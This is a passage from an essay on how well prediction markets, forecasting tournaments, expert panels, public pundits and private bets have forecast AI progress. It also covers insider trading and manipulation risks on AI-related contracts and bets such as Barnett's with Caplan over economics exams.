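Polymarket has rewritten its rules to address insiders explicitly, and some contracts have their own restrictions. The terms of Solflare's *Which AI will be the first to hit 1500 on Chatbot Arena?*, which people can trade through a cryptocurrency wallet, bar Arena's employees. Everyone else, including the staff of AI laboratories, may trade unless they hold important non-public information.

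OpenAI and Google say their policies forbid employees from betting on confidential information. By December 2025, other companies were extending their share-trading rules to prediction markets, according to The Information. These rules work only if someone can connect an account to a person. Polymarket points out that its trades are public and traceable, but they identify traders only by account name, so investigators still have to find out who owns each account. Prosecutors attribute one such account, "AlphaRaccoon", to Spagnuolo.

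### Whether insiders improve the price

Gizmodo reports that the exchanges courted people with inside information, on the grounds that their bets provide a "signal". The Deep View describes enthusiasts who consider insider trading a benefit because it moves the price towards the truth. For example, if a contract on a launch this week costs 40 cents and an engineer who knows the launch date buys until it costs 90, anyone who sees the new price can infer that a launch this week is likely.

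But the people who sold to her at 40 cents lose their money, and those who expect to meet more traders like her will offer worse prices or leave. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, one order in ten comes from an insider who knows the outcome, and everyone else buys "Yes" or "No" at random. If the event is going to happen, 55% of orders will be for "Yes", because that includes all of the insiders' 10% and half of the other 90%. If it isn't going to happen, 45% of orders will be for "Yes". So when somebody wants to buy "Yes", the chance of the event is 55%, and a trader who sells it for less than 55 cents loses money on average. By the same reasoning, a trader who pays more than 45 cents for "Yes" also loses money on average.

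The gap between bid and ask in this model equals the insiders' share of orders, so a 10% share produces a ten-cent gap. If half of the ordinary traders leave because of the gap, the insiders' share rises to 18% and the gap widens to 18 cents, which may drive out more of them. Dana and colleagues found in their experiment that wide gaps are bad for accuracy.

How far this goes in practice depends on why people trade. Those who bet for fun may accept bad prices, and thousands of people traded the Gemini contract despite the obvious risk that Google's staff might trade it too. A sponsor could also cover insiders' profits by funding an automated market maker like Hanson's.

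Prices also reflect less inside information than enthusiasts hope, because an insider earns more by hiding what she knows. Once her buying has pushed a contract's price from 40 cents to 90, she can't buy more at 40. Spagnuolo allegedly bet only hundreds of dollars that the singer D4vd would appear among the most searched people, when the market price implied this was unlikely, according to CBS News' *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading* (2026). Inside information can also be wrong. Prosecutors say he first bet on the rapper Kendrick Lamar to top the list, then placed new bets when Google's data changed.

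An article in Asterisk makes a more basic objection, that many markets which seem to produce new information only make private information public a little early. The winners of the GPT-5.2 bets placed them within days of the release. Even if they were insiders and the price revealed what they knew, the public gained only a few days' notice. Forecasts would be more useful on long-range questions, such as which company will lead in 2028, but insiders have far less to offer there.

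Insiders also make the markets' accuracy harder to judge. If they push prices on release-date contracts close to zero or one dollar in the last few days before settlement, those late prices will score well. An analyst could mistake the effect of leaked information for skill at forecasting AI. Scoring prices from 90 days before settlement would reduce the problem, but many AI contracts don't last that long.

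### Knowing a result and controlling it

According to Mondaq, the two cases behind the CFTC's advisory involved one trader who allegedly knew the outcome before the public and another who could control it. Trading on early knowledge moves the price towards an outcome that was coming anyway, but a trader who controls the result can change it to suit her bet, so a price that was a sound forecast may turn out wrong.

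Employees can easily influence a model's release date, especially by delaying it. Suppose an engineer spends $10,000 on 50,000 "No" contracts at 20 cents each, which pay $1 each if the model isn't launched by Friday. If she then reports a fault that takes until Monday to investigate, she makes a profit of $40,000. Her colleagues would find it hard to prove that she reported the fault for money, because engineers are supposed to report faults. Hurrying a launch is harder, since many people usually have to agree that the model is ready.

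Position limits reduce the temptation to trade on inside knowledge but don't remove it. Kalshi sets a "position accountability level" of $25,000 per trader for each model in its top-model contract. An exchange can normally ask a trader who exceeds such a level to explain the position.

A laboratory can influence its place on Arena by choosing when to submit a model and by training the model to write answers that voters like, whether or not they are more accurate. It has commercial reasons to do this even without a bet. An employee who knows that such a model is about to appear has inside knowledge, and one who adjusts the model to win a bet is manipulating the result. A trader with no connection to the laboratory could vote for the model he has bet on, but he would have to recognise it by its style, because Arena hides the names until he has voted.

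Companies have the most control over contracts on their own announcements. If a contract paid out when OpenAI announced that it had built artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people), a few executives could choose the definition and settle the contract with a press release. A 10% price would then partly be a forecast of whether the company would choose to make the claim. JD Supra expects regulators to look more closely at contracts that depend on the actions of one person or a small group, which would include a contract on an AGI announcement.

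### When each side knows the other

In a private wager, Ruth knows she is betting against Tom. If Tom worked for the company that makes the cooking robot, she could ask what he knew, demand better odds, exclude any demonstration his company had arranged, or refuse to bet. On Polymarket she would see only an account name and couldn't tell whether it belonged to an engineer at the company or to someone betting for fun.

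Bettors can also choose a subject that neither side controls. MacAskill and Moll bet on the output of the whole US economy, a figure that no company holds privately. A bet on whether a system will pass a particular test offers less protection against inside knowledge if one bettor works at a laboratory that is preparing for the test. But that bettor's name is known, so the opponent and anyone who later reads about the bet can take the bettor's job into account.

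People who bet privately have less protection against inside information than traders on an exchange. No exchange watches for suspicious trades, and they can't sell their side of the bet to someone else when the news leaks.

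## How crowd platforms and expert panels have done on AI questions

Metaculus, two large tournaments and several surveys have collected forecasts about AI since 2019, and many of those questions have now resolved. Their record is easier to interpret than that of the AI contracts on exchanges, because participants state their forecasts directly and many questions run for years. The older results are mainly of historical interest, because they concern much weaker systems and many of the forecasters had not yet seen ChatGPT.

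### Metaculus and the charge of being "near chance"

In 2023 three Metaculus staff members scored the site's resolved AI questions. These were 64 yes/no questions, with 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 people, and 88 numerical questions, with 13,683 forecasts from 1,114 people. The table gives the results for the community's median, the version that gives more weight to people with good records, and an uninformed forecaster who gives every yes/no question 50% and treats every value in a numerical question's range as equally likely. Lower scores are better.

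| Forecast | Yes/no questions (Brier score) | Numerical questions (continuous ranked probability score) |
|---|---|---|
| Community median | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Weighted forecast | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| No knowledge | 0.25 | 0.172 |

Metaculus staff were answering a critic who had called the community's performance on yes/no questions "near chance", citing a Brier score of 0.237 from a small subset of the questions. They replied that the score on the full set is 0.207, and that even this makes the forecasts look worse than they are, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average more than 0.207 on events with a probability between about 29% and 71%.

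The staff ran a simulation to see how much luck could affect the score. They assumed that the community's average probability on each question was exactly right, then repeatedly drew random outcomes for all 64 questions and scored the forecasts. The forecasts scored worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the runs.

The simulation shows that the score is compatible with perfect calibration, but not that the forecasts were very useful. Omar, who said 50% to everything, was calibrated too. The simulation also implies that a perfectly calibrated crowd would have scored better than 0.207 more than three-quarters of the time. The real crowd therefore did somewhat worse than its own probabilities implied, though the difference could easily be bad luck.

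A score of 0.25 is also easy to beat. If only 30% of a set of questions resolve Yes, someone who forecasts 30% on every question scores 0.21 without knowing anything about AI. The weighted forecast's 0.182 is better evidence of skill than the community's 0.207.

The crowd did better on numerical questions, where its score was 44% lower (better) than that of the no-knowledge forecast. Metaculus calculates that luck alone would produce such a lead less than 0.1% of the time. But a question with a needlessly wide range makes the no-knowledge forecast easy to beat. The weighting didn't help on these questions. The crowd had been overconfident on the ones that went worst, and the weighted version, which pushes forecasts further towards the extremes, increased the error.

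The 152 questions covered subjects such as laws, company strategy, export bans and the popularity of research fields, as well as what AI systems could do. Metaculus cautions that a good record across all of them doesn't guarantee a good forecast on any one question, such as when general AI will arrive.

### Benchmarks, computing power and paper counts

In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned a tournament that makes it possible to separate these subjects. Metaculus ran it with prize money and 111 questions, whose deadlines ranged from six months to more than six years away. By June 2023, 69 had resolved unambiguously, and *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined the weighted forecasts for bias.

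He measured where each result fell within the forecast. If a forecast gives an 80% chance that the best score on a test will be below 60, and the best score turns out to be 60, the result is at the 80th percentile. If forecasts are unbiased and well calibrated, results should be spread evenly from the 0th percentile to the 100th. A cluster of high percentiles means progress was faster than forecasters expected.

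Prieto found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems, and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, though chance could explain that. Errors in opposite directions cancelled out, so Prieto found no sign of bias over all the questions together.

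The underestimate of benchmark progress is more informative than the overestimates. Some of the worst misses on computing power came from a jump in the price of graphics chips, which Prieto attributes to shortages after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Other questions were about the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations rather than AI. The number of papers posted within six months depends partly on conference deadlines. Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus really had underestimated benchmarks, but he expected forecasters to learn from it, as he had.

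Prieto found no relationship between accuracy and the time from a question's closing date to its resolution. However, he was mostly comparing waits of under a year with waits of about two years, so this is little reason to trust a forecast for 2040. Accuracy also didn't depend on the number of forecasters, but every question had at least 25.

Overall accuracy was modest. Metaculus scores a numerical forecast by how many bits better it does than a flat forecast, which gives all values in the range equal probability. The tournament average was 0.70 bits, which means that forecasters typically gave the true value about 1.6 times the probability that a flat forecast would have. The average for all of Metaculus's numerical questions was 2.17 bits, or about 4.5 times. Peter Mühlbacher, who worked for Metaculus, objected in a comment that the comparison was unfair because many of the AI questions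 closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual for the site.

He also objected to Prieto's remark that only 70% of the forecasts beat a flat one. Someone who knows the exact odds for the sum of two dice can't forecast it any better, and she gives more probability than a flat forecast to the totals from 5 to 9 and less to the others. She therefore beats the flat forecast only when the total is from 5 to 9, which happens two-thirds of the time.

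The most striking underestimate came from another contest. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, ran it on Hypermind, a forecasting site that had also hosted Open Philanthropy's questions alongside Metaculus. The contest covered several benchmarks, including MATH, which consists of problems from school mathematics competitions. Forecasters expected the best score on MATH to reach about 13% by June 2022, but it reached 50%.

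### Experts against superforecasters in 2022

That same June, the Forecasting Research Institute opened the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and others specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics. They forecast, argued and revised their forecasts until October, and the organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

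Three of these were about language models' scores on MATH, MMLU (exam questions from dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The models did far better than participants had expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the results the models achieved.

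| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Both groups also gave low odds to an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The three benchmark failures aren't independent, because advances in the same few language models raised all of the scores, so a forecaster who misjudged how fast those models would improve would have missed all three. But the superforecasters' figures were less than half the experts' every time, so their proven skill at geopolitics didn't make up for knowing less about AI.

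Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The small differences between groups were not statistically significant, so the results do not show that experts forecast better in general. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public.

The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but they captured 0.01 million. So the tendency to underestimate progress seems to be specific to AI, or at least to software that can improve without anybody building factories.

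The typical participant failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of all participants was much more accurate than the typical individual. It may have beaten the no-change formula, but it did not beat the trend. A panel's forecast for an AI benchmark is therefore best read alongside an extrapolation of past scores.

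### Forecasts of 2025

In a more recent test, AI Digest, a website about AI trends, asked its readers to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025). While it was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that set records on several of the benchmarks in the survey.

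The respondents were an atypical group, most of whom had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives their median forecasts and the results. Respondents could also add a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and the last column shows how many of those ranges contained it.

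| Question for the end of 2025 | Value given at the start | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
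| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The median was close on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. That was far better than in 2022, and in a year when scores rose sharply. The ranges were also well calibrated, to a degree that few groups forecasting AI have shown. Across the seven questions, 77% of about 900 ranges contained the result, and on the five benchmarks alone 81% did.

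But seven outcomes are a small sample, however many people forecast them. Only about a third of respondents to each question gave a usable range, and they may have been more careful than the rest. Epoch AI also raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, so some OSWorld ranges counted as correct may not include the final figure.

The accuracy of the FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. The median was around 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before OpenAI announced o3, and around 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. The combined figure of 40% was almost exactly right because of how many people happened to answer in each period.

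The revenue forecasts were the furthest off. The starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the correct figure for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold, so even tripling the correct figure, to $19.2 billion, would have been far too low.

Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% that the cybersecurity rating would go from low to medium, 65% that the autonomy rating would do the same, and 30% that the rating for chemical, biological and similar weapons would go from medium to high. All three happened, so the forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time, though three questions are too few to show much. A fourth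 question, about persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework. OpenAI controlled the outcome, as a company does when a contract depends on its own announcements.

Some forecasters have publicly reviewed their own answers. One, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue, and noted that this is the reverse of the usual complaint about AI forecasts. The AI Futures Project is the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates its own development. In the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, three staff members report finishing 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, though the list includes only staff who agreed to be named. The project's 2026 survey closed in January, and its questions will resolve after the end of the year.

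### An expert panel since 2025

AI Digest's respondents mostly expected rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025, has a more mixed group of respondents. Every month it surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that most of LEAP's superforecasters earned that title years earlier in IARPA's tournament, where they forecast world politics rather than progress in language models.

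In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

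A reader commenting on the institute's post explained why the miss is less drastic than it sounds. The test had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. When the panel made its forecasts, each of the top four models had solved one, but between them they had solved three different problems. A model that could typically solve 14% of such problems would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time. The question also counts the best score by any model, so one lucky run can raise the answer but an unlucky run can't lower it. Forecasters should have allowed for that, but their median left little room for it.

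The spring 2026 survey asked for forecasts on a measure from METR, a research organisation. METR rates models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest tasks that any model completed 80% of the time took people an hour and a half. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

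The forecasts can't be scored until the question resolves at the end of the year. But most of the growth that the panel expected over eight months appeared in under three weeks, and a further gain of more than about 25 minutes would put the result above both medians. The same panel also predicted when a model would manage eight-hour tasks at the same success rate. The median expert said 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. Eight hours is less than one and a half doublings from 3 hours and 6 minutes, and the jump to Mythos was one doubling.

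Here the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts did, unlike in 2022. In both mid-2025 and spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 stands for technologies like electricity and the top level for changes as large as the rise of humans. The superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 levels, from 7.50 to 7.89, while the experts' rose by 0.20.

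The Forecasting Research Institute originally reported a 23% chance that AI would progress rapidly by 2030. The survey had asked people to predict what share of panellists would say in 2030 that a rapid scenario best matched the state of AI, so the 23% was a predicted share of panellists, not a probability. Someone could answer 23% while being certain that most panellists would not choose the rapid scenario. The institute changed the wording after readers objected, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

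### Dates for general AI

The panel's median expert gives an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. If they do, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. To qualify, a system on sale must beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the valuable tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. AI Digest's respondents gave a median of 2030 under a definition at least as demanding.

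Even a twenty-year disagreement about AI has so far not shown up in forecasters' short-run scores. On AI Digest's benchmark questions, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored slightly worse than those who expected them later, but a gap that size would arise by chance 39% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute found that near-term accuracy in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

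Respondents were about right on benchmarks, but that doesn't show that machines are on course to match people in 2030, which the AI Futures Project suggests is a naive reading of the result. Respondents who gave later dates were about right on benchmarks too. People who agree on next year's test scores can still disagree completely about how much they matter.

Forecasts of future dates can't be scored yet, but we can track how they change. Suppose a forecaster thinks general AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years, so her median is five years away. If a year passes without it and she learns nothing else, her median date should move half a year later, because only the last nine of those years remain possible. When a forecast date moves earlier, the news must have pointed to an earlier arrival strongly enough to outweigh this drift.

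Metaculus's median date for general AI moved earlier around some of the AI releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied. A single revision like this is not evidence of a mistake, because news can surprise anyone. But a forecaster who uses all her evidence should not be able to predict which way she will revise next. If she expects to move her date earlier next year, she should move it now. A long series of revisions in the same direction would suggest that forecasters had reacted too little each time, which would fit their record on benchmarks.

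### Why public predictions lean the other way

Forecasters in tournaments have more often underestimated AI's test scores than overestimated them. People who volunteer predictions in public tend to expect too much of AI. On the forum LessWrong, jessicata collects such predictions every year and grades the ones that have come due. Of 11 predictions about 2025, eight overestimated AI, one underestimated it, one was correct and one was partly correct.

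Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human by then. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. One account on X predicted that Manus, an AI agent, would replace half of all white-collar jobs with six more months of improvement. Another predicted a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions, but the best model reached 37.2%.

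The grading involves judgment. jessicata marked Amodei's prediction false in any sense that matters and did not accept the number of lines of code as a fair measure. Readers argued over whether he had meant lines of code, and whether he was talking about his own company or everywhere. Nobody had settled the terms beforehand, which two bettors would have had to do.

Most of the predictions also came without a probability, so a reader can only treat them as certainties. One exception was a 60% chance that during 2025 an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. No OpenAI model did, but a single miss doesn't show that the 60% forecast was wrong.

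jessicata points out that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to be those who expect impressive AI. This selection effect could account for much of the difference between the two records. Suppose 1,000 people each estimate the best score on some benchmark at the end of the year, and it turns out to be 50%. Of these people, 600 expected 30%, 300 expected 45% and 100 expected 75%. A survey of them all would find a median of 30%, far too low. If people post a prediction only when it sounds striking, and anything above 60% does, then the public record would contain 100 predictions, all of them too high. Both records would be accurate descriptions of the same 1,000 people.

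The choice of questions matters too. Tournament organisers like benchmarks because the answer is a number anyone can look up, and they tend to choose ones on which models still do badly. AI companies then work hard to raise those scores. Public predictions are more often about jobs, genius or general intelligence, where progress is slower or at least harder to see. But the subject can't be the whole explanation, since the prediction of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam was about a benchmark, and AI Digest's respondents underestimated revenue, which isn't a benchmark.

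The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the industry, reduces these distortions by committing to a fixed list of predictions every year and grading them all. It counts 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses from its 2018 to 2024 editions, a hit rate of 53% counting only full hits. Its ten predictions from 2025 produced 2 hits, 5 partial hits and 3 misses. The report grades its own predictions, though it publishes a reason for every verdict. The predictions are also chosen to be bold, so a hit rate near one-half may be respectable, but without stated probabilities readers cannot tell whether the forecasts were overconfident.

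A reader of jessicata's review proposed using software to collect and score every prediction that about a hundred prominent commentators have made in passing. The reviewer would then no longer choose which predictions to grade, though the commentators would still choose when to make them.

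## Private wagers on AI capabilities and how they ended

People who bet on a prediction have to agree on its terms first, which few of the public forecasters in jessicata's review had done. In about a dozen private wagers on AI, with stakes from one gelato to $25,000, some of the bettors spent longer arguing about the terms than about AI.

### A chess match and a gelato

In August 1968 David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, beat the computer scientist John McCarthy in a friendly game at an AI conference in Edinburgh. McCarthy said that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) reports that Levy offered to bet him £500 that none would, and that their host, Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side. The equal stakes implied a 50% chance that McCarthy was right. Levy recalls in *The History of Computer Chess* that he was earning £895 a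 year, so he had staked more than half his annual pay. Other researchers joined McCarthy's side later, and accounts put the final total at either £1,000 or £1,250.

The bet needed little judging, because the rules of chess determine who has won. Levy beat two leading programs in 1977 and another in August 1978. He then won the deciding match in Toronto against CHESS 4.7, which ran on a mainframe computer, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. The program won one game and drew another. Chesspedia's *Levy David Neil Lawrence (14.03.1945)* gives the score as 3½–1½, while other accounts give 4½–1½, which includes a sixth game that could not have changed the result.

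Levy won the money, but his wider forecasts had mixed success. In 1973 he wrote that he would still win if the bet ran for another ten years, to 1988. He was right by a single year, as the program Deep Thought beat him in 1989. He also doubted that any program would become an International Master before 2000, which was far too pessimistic. After the Toronto match he called his opponent "very, very much stronger than I had thought possible". The result of the bet alone did not show how fast the programs were catching up.

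In 2014, Alexei Efros and Jitendra Malik, who study computer vision at the University of California, Berkeley, made the "gelato bet". R-CNN, then a leading system for finding objects in photographs, first learned from ImageNet, a large collection of pictures labelled by hand. Efros thought the labels would soon be unnecessary. According to the terms quoted in Georgia Tech lecture slides, Malik would buy Efros one gelato if, by 23 September 2015, some method could match R-CNN on a standard test, Pascal VOC, without any extra human labels. Efros would owe nothing if he lost, so the terms don't imply a probability.

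Malik won the bet. In 2015 Efros and colleagues trained a network to work out how two patches of a photograph had been arranged, a task that needs no labels. This raised the detection score from 40.7 to 46.3, but training on ImageNet's labels raised it to 54.2. By 2017 another group had narrowed the gap to about four points with a larger network, but in 2019 researchers still described the hope of overtaking labelled training as unfulfilled. Label-free methods overtook it on this kind of test soon afterwards. Efros was right about the direction of research but about four years too early.

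### Seven milestones

In April 2022, a post on LessWrong put the chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels of capability within three to seven years at more than 30%. AI researchers Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett, who later bet Caplan on economic growth, called this strongly overstated in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it. They listed seven milestones and bet that no more than one would occur by a given date.

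Two people accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 against the pair's $500 that at least two milestones would occur by 1 January 2026, which implies a 50% chance. Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against their $500 that at least two would occur by 1 January 2030, which implies 75%. Barnett said he would probably lose the 2030 bet, but he took it because he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even.

The table gives the seven milestones, Barnett's comments on them after he had changed his mind, and their status on 1 January 2026.

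| Milestone | Barnett's later comment | Met by January 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% in every subject of MMLU | Guessing earns 25%, and the trend pointed to over 90% within a few years | Unclear, since developers usually reported only the average |
| A training run using over 10³⁰ operations, or costing $1 billion at cloud prices | Computing power was doubling every six months, which would be enough in about 3.5 years | Unclear, since laboratories rarely publish costs |
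| Over 90% on MATH without a calculator | About 80% of the problems need only routine methods | Very probably |
| Over 80% on the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test | Incorrect programs could pass its checks | Unclear, since few developers still used it |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | He may have been told it was harder than it is | Yes, in July 2025 |
| A robot that loads and unloads a dishwasher reliably at close to human speed | He still thought this one was hard | Almost certainly not |
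| Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive further than that in their lives | Almost certainly not |

Two milestones were enough for Barnett and Besiroglu to lose. The Olympiad result is the clearer of the two, because the MATH result could have been disputed. Several developers had reported scores above 90% on MATH by early 2025, but often on a sample of 500 problems instead of the full test. The terms also excluded any system trained on the test problems, and researchers had found signs of such contamination on MATH.

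In June 2022, when the best score on the MATH benchmark jumped to 50%, Barnett lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to about 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet. At those odds, he expected to break even on both. In November he said he would probably lose. He conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Besiroglu conceded that December, and both paid.

Barnett conceded the bet although he had not lost it. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% across the 57 subjects of MMLU, but he doubted that it had passed 80% in every subject. He wrote that if he won, it would probably be on a technicality. In a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, he gave the example that researchers might stop publishing results on the benchmarks he had chosen. In early 2025, more than a year after both had conceded, traders there still gave the pair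 an 8% chance of winning on the 2026 terms.

The people who set the milestones overestimated their difficulty because they hadn't looked at them closely. Barnett had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as a set of difficult competition problems. When he downloaded it, he found that many problems required only putting numbers into a formula. The previous best score, 6.9%, was low mostly because nobody had tried very hard. It came from a version of GPT-2, a small and already outdated model, but it had made the test look formidable.

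The way the milestones combined also hurt the sceptics. Suppose each of the seven had the same chance q of occurring by 2026, independently of the others. The chance that at most one would occur is

(1 − q)⁷ + 7q(1 − q)⁶,

which is 50% when q is about 23%. Barnett and Besiroglu could therefore have thought every milestone unlikely and still have had the worse side of an even bet. If all seven were certain to arrive together or not at all, they would have broken even with q at 50%. The truth was somewhere in between, because better language models help with exams, mathematics and programming but much less with dishes.

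Readers disputed whether the bet tested the original claim. One pointed out that a person who thinks dangerous AI is 30% likely has no reason to accept a bet that is profitable on average only if two milestones are more than 75% likely. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who thought AGI might be near should expect them to be likely. The original post's writer objected that AI could become dangerous by being good at writing software while robots still broke plates. Even so, the writer retracted the post and praised the bet offer as more constructive, so the challenge had roughly the effect on public argument that Caplan and Tabarrok say betting has.

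Barnett has a good point, but the reply about software is hard to answer. The bet was about tests, and its result did little to settle the larger question of how soon AI will transform the world. After conceding, Barnett said that if AGI meant doing very well in college exams, his median date had moved from about 2030 to 2025. If it meant radically transforming the human condition, his median had moved from about 2070 to 2047. A reader told him he ought to accept the original three-to-seven-year forecast. He declined and still disagreed with the winners, because he thought regulation or war could delay the effects of impressive software for a long time.

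### Six economics exams

Barnett took the opposite side in his next wager. In January 2023 Caplan reported that ChatGPT had scored 31 out of 100, a D, on his autumn 2022 midterm exam in labour economics. He thought this was typical of new technology and estimated that at least 95% of heavily promoted inventions fall far short of their promises. Barnett thought a D was remarkable because the best programs of ten years earlier could barely handle English, and he challenged Caplan to a bet.

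Caplan's *AI Bet!* (2023) describes a bet with Barnett in which each stakes $500. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, which may take each exam only once. Barnett wins if it gets an A or A− on at least five, and otherwise Caplan wins. With equal stakes, Barnett would normally need a 50% chance of winning to break even. But he paid his $500 at the start, and at 4% interest it would have grown to $633 in six years. If a win returns his stake along with Caplan's $500, he needs about a 63% chance. According to the terms, the amounts already allow for expected inflation.

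Caplan will grade the exams himself, by the same standard he uses for his students. If Barnett thinks an exam is flawed or the grading unfair, he can appeal to Tabarrok, who may replace that exam with an earlier one. If Tabarrok excludes more than four exams, the bet is cancelled and Barnett gets his money back. If either man dies or becomes incapacitated before they finish the bet, Caplan's heirs keep the $500.

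GPT-4 came out two months later, and both men tested it on the exam ChatGPT had done badly on. Caplan gave it 73 points in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* (2023). This would have been the fourth-highest score in his class, where 60 was enough for an A. Barnett gave it 66 in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*.

| Part of the exam | Points available | Caplan's score | Barnett's score |
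|---|---|---|---|
| Six true-or-false questions with explanations | 60 | 41 | 49 |
| Short answer on the minimum wage | 20 | 17 | 8 |
| Short answer on trade and immigration | 20 | 15 | 9 |
| Total | 100 | 73 | 66 |

The totals are close only because large differences cancelled out. Each man used a separate run of GPT-4, so some of the differences come from the model. GPT-4 answered "False" in Caplan's run and "True" in Barnett's when asked whether flaws in the student loan market make a selfish person keener to stay in education. The rest come from the graders. GPT-4's answers in both runs confused a rise in demand for labour with a rise in the quantity that employers want at a lower wage. Caplan took off three points for this, while Barnett, who was trying to imitate Caplan's strictness, took off twelve for this and other faults. If the score on one question can vary this much, an AI that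 averages just above 60 could easily miss an A on two exams out of six.

Caplan at first suspected that GPT-4 had been trained on the answers on his blog, though friends assured him that its training data was too old to include them. He then tested it on an exam from a new course, which had no earlier exams it could have been trained on. GPT-4 got the highest score in the class, as he reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (2023).

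Caplan admitted, "Base rates have clearly failed me." He had expected a C in 2023, a B in three years, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If each of six exams has an independent 50% chance of an A, the chance of at least five As is 7 in 64, or 11%, so on that forecast he was right to consider an even bet a bargain. Three months later he put his own chance of winning at 10–15%, roughly the chance his original forecast gave Barnett. That implies about a 90% chance of an A on each exam.

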